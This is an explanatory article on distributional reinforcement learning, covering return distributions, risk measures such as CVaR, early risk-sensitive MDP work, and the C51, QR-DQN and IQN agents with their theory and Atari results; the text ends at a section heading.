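# Distributional reinforcement learning: learning the whole range of returns, and what it does for performance and attitudes to risk

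## Returns, averages and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Most such programs learn the average total reward that follows each action. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns a probability distribution over the possible totals. Researchers first wanted this distribution so that they could handle risk, since two actions with the same average can differ greatly in how badly they may turn out. Since 2017 they have also built it into programs that choose actions only by their average, and those programs have often scored higher as a result. More recently, researchers have also used these methods to train language models.

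### The agent and its return

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the current *state*, picks an *action*, and receives the next state and a number called the *reward*. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a push of the joystick, and the reward the points just scored. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. The same action in the same state may lead to different rewards and next states, and the policy may choose actions at random.

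The *return* is the total reward from some point on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The return, Z, is random because it depends on chance events along the way. The *return distribution* gives the probabilities of its different values when the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. The mean of this distribution is the *value*, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s.

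The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest mean return, and Murphy's book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines the problem this way. Richard Bellman, the mathematician behind much of the theory, wrote in 1957 that judging a policy by some average of its outcomes was "fairly unanimously accepted". Bellemare's lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, take this remark as a starting point.

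### Learning a mean by bootstrapping

An agent could estimate a value by playing to the end many times and averaging the totals. That is slow, and Bellman's equation offers a shortcut. The return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so the means must obey the same relation:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ Q(S′, A′)]

Here R is the reward, S′ the next state, A′ the action that the policy picks there, and E the average over everything random.

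An agent can turn the equation into a learning rule. Suppose it values an action at 4. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where it values its next action at 5. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The agent moves that estimate a small part of the way to the target, say a tenth, to 4.15. This is called *bootstrapping*, because the target for one prediction contains another of the agent's own predictions. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes it with a textbook phrase, learning "a guess from a guess". Both guesses may be wrong, but the procedure works because real rewards keep entering the targets and the discount shrinks the errors in the guesses. If the agent could apply the equation exactly to every state at once, each pass would reduce its largest error to at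 most γ times its previous size.

So far the policy is fixed. To find a good policy, the method called Q-learning puts the highest-valued next action into the target, in place of the action that the current policy would pick:

target = R + γ maxₐ′ Q(S′, a′)

For a small problem the agent can keep its values in a table, with one entry for each state and action, but a video game has far too many possible screens for that. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, the deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in the pixels and outputs an estimate of each joystick action's value. Training nudges each estimate towards the Q-learning target. The agent also stores its past experience and trains on samples drawn from it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) call this critical in *From Pixels to Actions* and report that performance fell sharply without it. With the same network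 design and settings for every game, DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games, and it passed 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of the 49. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. DQN predicted only the mean return for each action, so it was the natural agent to modify when researchers later asked what predicting a whole distribution would add.

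### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode, so the reward is the whole return. Action A always gives a reward of 5. Action B gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. B's mean is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so an agent that maximises the mean always chooses B and gets −30 on one try in ten.

A *risk-neutral* agent weights each outcome by its probability. A *risk-averse* agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and a *risk-seeking* agent gives extra weight to good ones. The same animal can switch between these attitudes. In a 1980 foraging experiment described in Bellemare's slides, well-fed birds preferred a steady amount of food to a fifty-fifty gamble, while hungry birds preferred the gamble.

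To act on such an attitude, an agent needs to summarise the distribution with a number other than the mean. One option is a *quantile*. The quantile at level τ is the smallest return y for which the probability of getting y or less is at least τ. The quantile at 0.5 is the median. In finance, a low quantile is called "value at risk". B's quantile is −30 at every level up to 0.1 and 10 at every level above that.

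A single quantile can mislead, though. B's quantile at 0.2 is 10, so an agent that compares 0.2-quantiles prefers B and pays no attention to the loss of 30. It would still prefer B if the loss were 3,000. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging everything below the cut-off. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which one can write as an average of quantiles:

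CVaR(α) = (1/α) × the integral of the quantile function from 0 to α

For B at α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the whole 0.1 of probability at −30 and another 0.1 taken from the 0.9 at 10. The mean of that fifth is (0.1 × −30 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −10. The definition of conditional value-at-risk requires taking only part of the probability at a value when the cut-off falls within it, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes as splitting the atom of probability at the cut-off. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev, worked out the measure for distributions with such atoms, because financial models built from a finite list of scenarios always have them.

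| Measure | A | B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR at 1) | 5 | 6 | B |
| Quantile at 0.2 | 5 | 10 | B |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | −10 | A |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Mean of the best fifth | 5 | 10 | B |

An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore takes A. At α = 1 the "worst fraction" includes every return, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α falls, so does B's CVaR, and the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.8. CVaR is one of the distortion risk measures, a family whose other members reweight the quantiles differently.

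Bellemare and colleagues are explicit that the return distribution describes only the randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, such as action B's one-in-ten chance of losing 30, and no amount of experience will remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the agent's own ignorance, which more data could reduce. An agent that has tried B ten times has a 35% chance of never having seen the loss. An agent that has not seen it would believe that B always pays 10, and its learned distribution would have no spread, even though it still knows little about B. A cautious rule applied to a learned distribution guards against the risks the agent has learned, but it may do nothing about the others.

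### Return distributions before 2017

The mathematical study of such problems began with known environments, where nobody had to learn anything and the task was to compute the best policy. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which Howard and Matheson published in 1972, replaced the mean return with its *certain equivalent*: the sure payment that a decision maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. They assumed a constant degree of risk aversion θ, for which the certain equivalent is

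−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θZ)]

For small θ this is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. At θ = 0.05, action B, with its mean of 6, is worth only as much as a certain return of about 0.12, so A is clearly preferred. The two actions are equally good near θ = 0.012. The exponential is also practical because the exponential of a sum is a product, so rewards already collected factor out of the comparison between actions, and a step-by-step recursion like Bellman's still works.

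Jaquette's *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (1973) ranks policies by the moments of their returns, which are the averages of the return's powers (the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on). The criterion prefers the higher mean return, breaks ties by the lower mean square, breaks any remaining ties by the higher mean cube, and continues through all the moments. This amounts to being very slightly risk-averse. An agent following it would still choose B over A, because B has the higher mean, but would prefer a guaranteed return of 6 to B. Jaquette proved that some policy that depends only on the current state is best by this criterion, and gave an algorithm that finds all such policies in finitely many steps. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) returned to exponential utility and showed that, over an unlimited horizon, the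 best policy may have to change with time.

In 1982 Sobel gave an expression for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed policy. *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) lists Sobel with Mandl and Jaquette as the people who opened up the subject. One can see why a recursion exists by squaring the return. If Z = R + γZ′, where Z′ is the return from the next state, then

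Z² = R² + 2γRZ′ + γ²Z′²

so an agent that knows the mean and the mean square of the return in every next state can work out the mean square here, and the variance follows.

Finding the policy with the best balance of mean and variance is much harder than computing the variance of a given policy. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989) used nonlinear programming to approach the problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that several versions of it are NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Bellman's method relies on a best plan consisting of best plans for its later parts, a property this problem lacks.

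Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010) took the step from computing whole distributions to learning them in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote Bellman's equation for cumulative probabilities. The return from the current state is at most η exactly when the return from the next state is at most (η − R)/γ. With the earlier reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 5.5 exactly when the return from the next state is at most 5. Averaging over rewards, next states and next actions gives the whole distribution at the current state in terms of the distributions one step later.

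Their algorithm keeps a collection of possible returns for each state. After every step, the agent picks some returns at random from the current state's collection and replaces each with the reward plus γ times a return drawn at random from the next state's collection. This is bootstrapping again, with samples instead of means. Averaging the lowest returns in a collection gives the CVaR for a cautious agent, and averaging the highest gives it for a bold one.

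A companion method assumes that the distribution of returns has a particular shape and learns its parameters. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) tested it in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* on a small grid with a goal worth 12 and a cliff beside the path. The agent moved in its chosen direction only 70% of the time, which made walking near the edge risky. In one version, the penalty for a fall averaged 10 but was occasionally very large. Ordinary Q-learning reached a mean return of 12.75, but its 0.01 quantile was −13.58. An agent that assumed a bell curve and maximised the 0.1 quantile had a lower mean return, 10.00, but a higher 0.01 quantile, 2.50.

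That is about what one would hope for from a cautious agent, but the result depended on the assumed shape of the distribution. With a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, the agent with the same cautious goal had a 0.01 quantile of −19.56, worse than that of ordinary Q-learning. Its mean return was higher, at 13.06. The proposed explanation is that the Laplace version limits how far any single surprising reward can move the estimate, so rare huge losses disturb it less.

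This was perhaps the closest anyone came, before 2017, to showing that using a distribution could raise the average score. The 2010 paper made a related suggestion, that an agent might favour actions with a high upper tail early on, in order to explore, and switch to the mean later. Neither idea gives an agent that always acts on the mean a reason to learn the rest of the distribution. In theory there was no such reason, because Bellman's equation for the mean needs only the means of the next states. In the bell-curve version of the cliff agent, the update for the mean was the standard one, so the learned spread had no effect on it. When Bellemare and colleagues introduced C51, the first deep distributional agent, they described the earlier work as serving specific purposes, chiefly risk, and proposed learning the distribution even where the agent would use only its mean.

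## The first deep distributional agent, 2017

C51 is DQN with a different output. Its network gives a probability for each of 51 possible returns for each action, instead of one estimated mean. Bellemare and colleagues published it with a theory of what happens when an agent learns return distributions by bootstrapping, but the agent worked much better than the theory could explain.

### Bellman's equation without the averages

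Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, explain distributional reinforcement learning with the example of a commuter. Her train journey has three legs of five minutes each, but one day in five the train breaks down and the trip takes 15 minutes longer. The mean journey time is therefore 18 minutes. Bellman's equation predicts 18 minutes from the first station, 13 from the second and, if nothing has gone wrong yet, 8 from the third. But every actual journey takes either 15 or 30 minutes. A distributional version predicts both possibilities at each station, giving 15 or 30 minutes from the first, 10 or 25 from the second and 5 or 20 from the third.

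In the notation of returns, the distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not be equal on any one occasion. Three things on the right are random: the reward R, the next state and action (S′, A′), and the return from there. The theory assumes that they are independent. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary equation for Q.

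For means, each exact pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. To ask whether the same holds for distributions, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Bellemare and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which compares quantiles. If F⁻¹(τ) and G⁻¹(τ) are the quantiles of two distributions at level τ, the distance is

d_p(F, G) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(τ) − G⁻¹(τ)|ᵖ dτ )^(1/p)

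With p = 1, this distance is the average gap between the quantiles. In the earlier example of a sure 5 and a gamble on 10 or −30, the quantiles differ by 35 over the lowest tenth of levels and by 5 over the rest, so the distance is 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 5 = 8. For a whole table of estimates, the relevant error is the largest distance at any state and action.

For a fixed policy, each pass multiplies this error by at most γ. Adding the same independent reward to two returns cannot push their distributions further apart. Multiplying both returns by γ multiplies every gap between their quantiles by γ. Averaging over the possible next states cannot produce a distance greater than the largest one among them. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes bring the error below 1% of its starting size, whatever the first guess. A further pass leaves only the true distributions unchanged. The variance and the higher moments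 converge too.

Whether an update brings two estimates of the return closer together depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one estimate puts all its probability on a next return of 4, and another puts all of it on 5. After a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, they become 4.6 and 5.5, so the Wasserstein distance between them falls from 1 to 0.9. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, stays at 1 because the two estimates never overlap.

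### Why greedy updates can misbehave

An agent looking for a good policy updates as Q-learning does, using the next action with the highest estimated mean return. The mean returns still converge to the best achievable values at the usual rate, but the distributions may not converge.

Bellemare and colleagues show the trouble with two states and no discount. The first state leads to the second with no reward. In the second, a safe action pays 0 and a gamble pays 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, after which the episode ends. The gamble is better by ε. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose that every estimate is correct except that for the gamble, which is slightly too low:

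| | First state | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 1.01 or −0.99 | 0 | 1.01 or −0.99 |
| Estimate | 1.01 or −0.99 | 0 | 0.99 or −1.01 |
| After one update | 0 | 0 | 1.01 or −0.99 |

The estimated mean of the gamble is −0.01, so the greedy choice in the second state is the safe action, and the update copies that action's certain return of 0 into the first state. The largest Wasserstein error rises from 0.02 to 1, even though the largest error in the means falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The Wasserstein error rises because a tiny error in the mean changed the choice of action, and the two actions have very different distributions.

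In this case another update corrects the error, since the estimate for the gamble is now right. With ε = 0 the error can be permanent. Both actions then have mean 0, so both are optimal and the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it picks the gamble whenever the first state's estimate is a guaranteed return of 0, and the safe action otherwise, that estimate alternates forever between the two distributions, although its mean is always correct.

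In general, the estimates are guaranteed only to approach the set of distributions that an agent could get by following optimal policies, possibly a different one at each step. Some of these distributions can't come from repeating the same policy at every step. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that at every step the agent can take either a sure reward of ½ or a coin flip between 0 and 1. Always taking the sure reward gives a return of exactly 1. Always flipping gives a return spread evenly between 0 and 2. Taking the sure reward once and flipping from then on gives a return spread evenly between ½ and 1½, which no unchanging policy produces, even a randomised one. The estimates do converge to a single distribution if there is only one optimal policy or if the agent always breaks ties in the same order.

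Bellemare and colleagues left open whether these oddities arise in practice, and whether policies that choose at random would behave better. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that such policies can behave better. Their method penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, such as one that picks every action equally often, and a *temperature* sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty favours actions with higher values but never switches abruptly between them, so a small error in the means can't flip the choice, and the distributions converge.

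The penalty also makes the policy slightly worse than optimal, and lowering the temperature towards zero brings back some of the old ambiguity. The policy depends on the values divided by the temperature, so an error in the values may still affect the policy even as the error shrinks. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this by estimating the values at a much lower temperature than the one the agent acts on. If the number of actions is finite, then as both temperatures fall, the policy approaches one that chooses only optimal actions, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Their method is the first proven to converge in this way to the return distribution of an optimal policy, though the proof does not establish how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

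### How C51 learns

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so C51 fixes a grid of possible returns, the *atoms*, and learns only their probabilities. There are 51 atoms, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, which puts them 0.4 apart. This narrow range can serve games with scores in the hundreds of thousands because DQN's training procedure, which C51 mostly keeps, cuts every reward to between −1 and 1. For each action the network outputs 51 unrestricted numbers θᵢ, and a *softmax* turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

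pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

One learning step starts from a stored experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and runs as follows.

1. A *target network*, an older copy of the network that stays frozen for a while, supplies the return distribution of every action in the next state.
2. The agent computes each distribution's mean, Σ zᵢpᵢ, where zᵢ is the return at atom i, and picks the action with the highest.
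3. It multiplies every atom of that action's distribution by γ and adds the reward. Anything that lands outside the range from −10 to 10 moves to the nearer end. If the episode has ended, all the probability goes to the reward itself.
4. The shifted atoms now lie between the grid points, so the agent *projects* them back: it splits each one's probability between its two neighbours on the grid, with the nearer neighbour getting more.
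5. The agent adjusts the network so that its prediction for the original state and action moves towards this target.

A grid of three atoms, at 0, 5 and 10, shows how the projection works. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state's distribution has probability 0.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 10. The atom at 0 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. That is a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability, 0.4, goes to 0 and the other 0.1 goes to 5. The atom at 10 moves to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is already on the grid, so it keeps its 0.5. The target therefore has probability 0.4 at 0, 0.1 at 5 and 0.5 at 10.

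Its mean is 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, the same as the ordinary Bellman target, 1 + 0.9 × 5. The projection preserves the mean as long as no atom lands outside the grid. (With a reward of 2, the upper atom would move to 11, the agent would cut it back to 10, and the mean would be 6 instead of 6.5.) With the reward of 1, the projection widens the distribution slightly, raising its standard deviation from 4.5 to about 4.7. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that many of the learned distributions looked like bell curves, even though the Atari emulator is deterministic, and they suspected that this kind of blurring was the cause.

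For step 5, C51 uses the *cross-entropy loss*, the standard loss for training a network to sort things into classes:

loss = −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

where mᵢ is the target probability of atom i and pᵢ the predicted one. The loss is lowest when the two agree. If the network currently predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the example, its mean is 6.5 and the loss is 1.11, against a minimum of 0.94. Training raises θ for the atom at 0, lowers it for the atom at 5 and leaves the atom at 10 alone, and the mean comes down as a result. The critic in *XQCfD* (2026) still uses the same projection and loss.

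To act, C51 takes the action with the highest mean, apart from an occasional random action for exploration, just as DQN does.

### The gap between the theory and the agent

The theory is about Wasserstein distance, but C51 does not minimise it, because an agent sees only one sampled outcome at a time. Suppose that the true return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the agent predicts 0 with probability p. The Wasserstein distance to the true distribution is |p − ½|, which is smallest at the right answer. But the distance to a single outcome is 1 − p when the outcome is 0 and p when it is 1. These average ½ whatever p is, so minimising the average sampled distance does not favour the right answer. In a small test on a grid world with a cliff, training on sampled Wasserstein distances settled on the wrong distributions, while C51's method came close to the true ones, even as measured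 by Wasserstein distance.

The projection opens a second gap. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that once it is included, an update need not shrink the Wasserstein distance for any p above 1, even with a fixed policy. They rescued the method with the *Cramér distance*, which compares cumulative probabilities in place of quantiles:

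ℓ₂(F, G) = ( ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx )^(1/2)

By this measure, a projected update for a fixed policy multiplies the error by at most √γ, so repeated updates converge, though the grid keeps the result from matching the true distribution exactly. If all returns lie within the grid's range, the squared error is at most the spacing of the atoms divided by 1 − γ. This guarantees accuracy as the grid becomes finer, but the bound is too large to be useful for C51. With atoms 0.4 apart and DQN's discount of 0.99, it is 40, while the squared distance between any two distributions on a range 20 wide is at most 20.

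Rowland and colleagues also proved that learning from samples converges for a fixed policy, and that with greedy updates it finds the best policy if there is only one. The second proof depends on the projection preserving the mean. If the projection instead moved each shifted atom to its nearest grid point, the mean in the example above would be 5 instead of 5.5, and errors like that can change which action looks best.

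Both proofs cover agents that keep a separate distribution for every state and action and update it by blending the old estimate with the target, instead of following the gradient of the cross-entropy as C51 does. Eight years after C51, *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proved convergence with the same kind of loss as C51, for a version of the algorithm that rescales the gradient.

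### Results on Atari

Bellemare and colleagues chose C51's settings using five Atari games, then tested it on 57, including those five. The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The agents listed between DQN and C51 are improved versions of DQN. Double DQN changes how the agent values the next action, the dueling design changes the network's layout, and prioritised replay trains more often on surprising experiences.

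| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human | Games above DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 | – |
| Double DQN | 307% | 118% | 33 | 43 |
| Dueling | 373% | 151% | 37 | 50 |
| Prioritised replay | 434% | 124% | 39 | 48 |
| Prioritised and dueling | 592% | 172% | 39 | 44 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 | 50 |

The paper first gave C51's mean score as 1010%. According to an erratum, the test episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the standard limit of 30 minutes. Enforcing the limit cut the Atlantis score from 3.7 million to 841,075, or from 22,824% of human performance to 5,199%, which lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 points to 701%. Atlantis still accounts for about 91 of those 701 points. The median did not change and is the better guide. It is more than double DQN's but only six points above that of the best rival, though that rival combined several improvements to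 DQN and C51 used none of them.

C51 scored lower than DQN on six games, including Robotank and Star Gunner, and tied on Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored 0. Its biggest successes include Seaquest (266,434 against DQN's 5,861) and two games in which rewards are rare, Venture (1,520 against 163) and Private Eye (15,095 against 147). Bellemare and colleagues take the last two results as a sign that distributions carry information about rare events better than means do.

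These figures are each agent's best evaluation during training, which makes an agent with erratic scores look better than it is. A separate comparison used C51's scores while it was still learning, averaged over three runs. Within 50 million frames, C51 had overtaken a DQN fully trained on 200 million frames in 45 of the 57 games. Each frame took more computation, however, and C51 trained at about 75% of DQN's speed.

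An agent in a deterministic game might also do well by memorising a sequence of moves, so the researchers ran a test in which the game rejected the agent's chosen action with probability 0.25 on every frame. C51 still beat DQN, by 126% on average but by only 21.5% in the median game, on a scale set by the scores of DQN and random play.

Bellemare and colleagues also tried 5, 11, 21 and 51 atoms on the five games used for tuning, and more atoms always gave better scores. The agent could do badly with too few atoms, but with 51 it beat DQN on all five games. A version with only two atoms beat DQN on three of the five. A distribution on two fixed atoms is fully determined by its mean, so this version could represent nothing about the return that DQN could not.

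None of this isolates the effect of learning the distribution, because C51 also replaced DQN's squared error with cross-entropy, confined returns to a fixed range, and used the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp. The range and one of Adam's settings were tuned on the five games.

### Five guesses at the reason

Bellemare and colleagues called it surprising that an agent that acts only on the mean should gain anything from learning the rest of the distribution. It would gain nothing with an exact table of values, so they offered five reasons that apply when a network has to approximate the values.

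1. Greedy updates can keep an approximating agent switching between policies without settling, a problem known as chattering. C51 moves its prediction only a little way towards each target, so it may average over the distributions of the different policies and soften the effect.
2. Different situations can look the same to the agent. In Pong, the exact moment at which a point registers depends on the game's hidden internal state, and C51 learned a distribution with two peaks, one for each possibility. Modelling such apparent randomness explicitly may give the network a steadier target.
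3. Predicting many things at once often helps a network learn, and a distribution supplies many predictions. Unlike the extra prediction tasks that other researchers had added to their agents, these bear directly on how well the agent does.
4. A distribution gives the designer a natural place to build in assumptions. Limiting returns to the range from −10 to 10, for instance, treats everything above 10 as equally good. A similar limit on DQN's values made it worse on most games.
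5. Cross-entropy between distributions on a fixed grid may simply be an easy loss to minimise.

In their less formal account, Gendron-Bellemare and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the agent's ability to model its own randomness. In one Space Invaders scene, for example, three of the six actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51 gave those actions a substantial probability of a return of 0 and kept that outcome separate from survival, whereas DQN would have averaged the two. Researchers began testing such explanations in 2018. The original paper also predicted that a method which came closer to minimising the Wasserstein distance would do better still, and researchers soon tested this with quantile methods.

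## Learning quantiles instead of probabilities, 2018

C51 users have to choose its grid of possible returns before training starts, and choosing well takes some knowledge of the task. A narrow range cuts off real returns, while a wide one leaves the atoms far apart. The spacing is also the same in every state, regardless of how the returns there are distributed. For example, if all the returns from a state lie between 2 and 2.3, and C51's nearest atoms are at 2 and 2.4, it can only divide the probability between those two atoms, which preserves only the mean of the returns.

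Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, an agent that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, the reverse of C51. For each action, its network outputs N numbers, θ₁ to θ_N, each representing a return with probability 1/N. These numbers can take any value, so the designer doesn't have to guess a range, and the agent doesn't have to project its targets onto a grid.

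N equally likely returns come closest to a given distribution, in 1-Wasserstein distance, when θᵢ is the quantile at level

τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N

With N = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoints of five equal bands of probability. The fit can still be poor when N is small. For the earlier gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 otherwise, the lowest level with N = 4 is 0.125. All four quantiles are therefore 10, so the approximation omits the loss and has a mean of 10 instead of 6. With N = 10, the lowest quantile is −30 and the other nine are 10, which gives the correct mean. So reducing a distribution to quantiles can change its mean, even where C51's projection would preserve it.

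### The quantile update

An agent can learn a quantile from one sampled return at a time. Let θ be its estimate of the quantile at level τ, y the sampled return and α the step size. The update is

θ ← θ + α (τ − 1[y < θ])

where 1[y < θ] equals 1 if y is below θ and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 of a step when y is above it and falls by 0.9 of a step when y is below it. If p is the probability that y falls below θ, the average movement, in steps, is

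0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.9 × p = 0.1 − p

So θ drifts up while fewer than one outcome in ten lies below it, drifts down when more than one in ten does, and settles where the proportion is exactly one in ten. Only the direction of the error matters, so a return of −3,000 moves the estimate no further than a return of −30.

This rule is gradient descent on the *quantile regression loss*, which economists used long before machine-learning researchers did. With u = y − θ, the loss is

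ρ_τ(u) = |τ − 1[u < 0]| × |u|

At level 0.1, an estimate that is too low costs 0.1 per unit of error, and one that is too high costs 0.9.

The quantile loss also avoids the sampling problem that kept C51 from minimising Wasserstein distance. The 1-Wasserstein distance between N estimates and a single observed return y is the average of |y − θᵢ|. Every estimate has the same loss, so minimising it over many samples would pull all of them to the median. Dabney and colleagues proved that switching from probabilities to quantiles does not solve this by itself. The quantile loss solves it by weighting the errors differently for each estimate.

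### From the update to an agent

QR-DQN applies this loss to bootstrapped targets. From the next state it picks the action a* with the highest mean return, as C51 does, and then compares each of its N estimates with each of N targets:

δᵢⱼ = R + γθⱼ(s′, a*) − θᵢ(s, a)

Suppose N = 2, so the levels are 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state's two returns are 0 and 10, which makes the targets 1 and 10. If the current estimates are 3 and 8, each has one target below it and one above. On average, the lower estimate moves by 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 of a step and the upper one by 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. Repeated updates move them towards 1 and 10, whose mean is 5.5, the ordinary Bellman target.

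The plain quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero, so it pushes as hard on an estimate that is off by 0.01 as on one that is off by 5. Suspecting that this would hamper a neural network, Dabney and colleagues smoothed the corner with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

L_κ(δ) = ½δ² if |δ| ≤ κ, and κ(|δ| − ½κ) otherwise

The full loss for one stored experience is the *quantile Huber loss*, summed over estimates and averaged over targets:

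loss = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |τᵢ − 1[δᵢⱼ < 0]| × L_κ(δᵢⱼ)

They set κ = 1 and chose N = 200 after trying 10, 50, 100 and 200 on five games. With N = 200, each experience gives 40,000 pairs.

The smoothed loss no longer has its minimum exactly at a quantile. If the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the quantiles at 0.25 and 0.75 are 0 and 1, but minimizing the smoothed loss gives 0.25 and 0.75. The learned distribution is then half as wide as the true one. The distortion is smaller for errors larger than κ, but small errors are probably common on Atari, where training keeps the rewards small.

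The method differed from DQN only in its wider output layer, its loss and its use of the Adam optimiser, which C51 also used. On the 57 Atari games, the version with the smoothed quantile loss reached a mean of 915% of human performance and a median of 211%, both higher than C51's, and it beat DQN on 54 games. The version with the plain quantile loss reached a mean of 881% and a median of 199%.

Both quantile agents scored higher than C51, as the C51 paper had predicted for methods that came closer to minimising the Wasserstein distance. But a closer match to the theory evidently wasn't all that mattered, because the plain version, the one of the two that minimises that distance, scored lower than the other. It also passed human level on 38 games, two fewer than C51.

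### One network for every level

QR-DQN learns quantiles only at 200 fixed levels. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) made the level an input to the network instead. Their agent, IQN, computes the quantile at a level τ as follows.

1. DQN's convolutional layers turn the screen into a list of features, ψ(s).
2. The agent draws τ at random between 0 and 1 and computes the 64 numbers cos(0), cos(πτ), cos(2πτ) and so on up to cos(63πτ).
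3. A small trained layer turns these cosines into a second list, φ(τ), of the same length as the first. Its j-th entry is φⱼ(τ) = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ cos(πiτ) + bⱼ), where the weights w and b are learned.
4. The agent multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and DQN's remaining layers turn the product into one return for each action.

The slow cosines barely change between nearby levels and the fast ones change a lot, so the network can represent both gentle slopes and sudden jumps in the quantile function. The researchers chose multiplication because it forces the level to interact with the features of the screen, even though the remaining layers are shallow. Other ways of combining the level and the features did about as well on six test games.

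For each update, IQN draws one set of quantile levels for its estimates and another for its targets, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair of estimate and target. To act, it averages the estimated returns at 32 random levels for each action and takes the action with the highest average. The researchers also tried drawing only low levels, to make the agent cautious. The detail with which the agent can describe a distribution is now limited by the size of the network and the amount of training, rather than by the number of outputs.

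The same paper compared IQN with Rainbow, which was then the best agent on these games. Rainbow is C51 plus five other improvements: prioritised replay, Double DQN, the dueling design, learned noise for exploration, and targets that add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. The human gap in the table is the average shortfall on games where the agent plays worse than a human, so lower is better.

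| Agent | Mean | Median | Human gap | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 0.334 | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 0.152 | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 0.165 | 3 |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% | 0.141 | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1189% | 230% | 0.144 | 2 |

IQN closes about half of the gap between QR-DQN and Rainbow on the mean, and two thirds of it on the median, without any of Rainbow's five additions. It needed 100 million frames to reach the level that QR-DQN reached in 200 million. When episodes began from positions taken from human play, IQN's median was 162% and Rainbow's was 153%. Rainbow's higher mean in the table comes entirely from games on which both agents beat humans.

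QR-DQN's advantage over C51 is less secure. Its scores here are averages over three runs, and they are lower than the 915% mean and 211% median in its own paper. The median is 18 points lower, which is more than QR-DQN's remaining 15-point lead over C51, and C51's score comes from a single run. C51 also has the smaller human gap, so QR-DQN gained mostly on games that agents already played well.

### Where quantile learning settles

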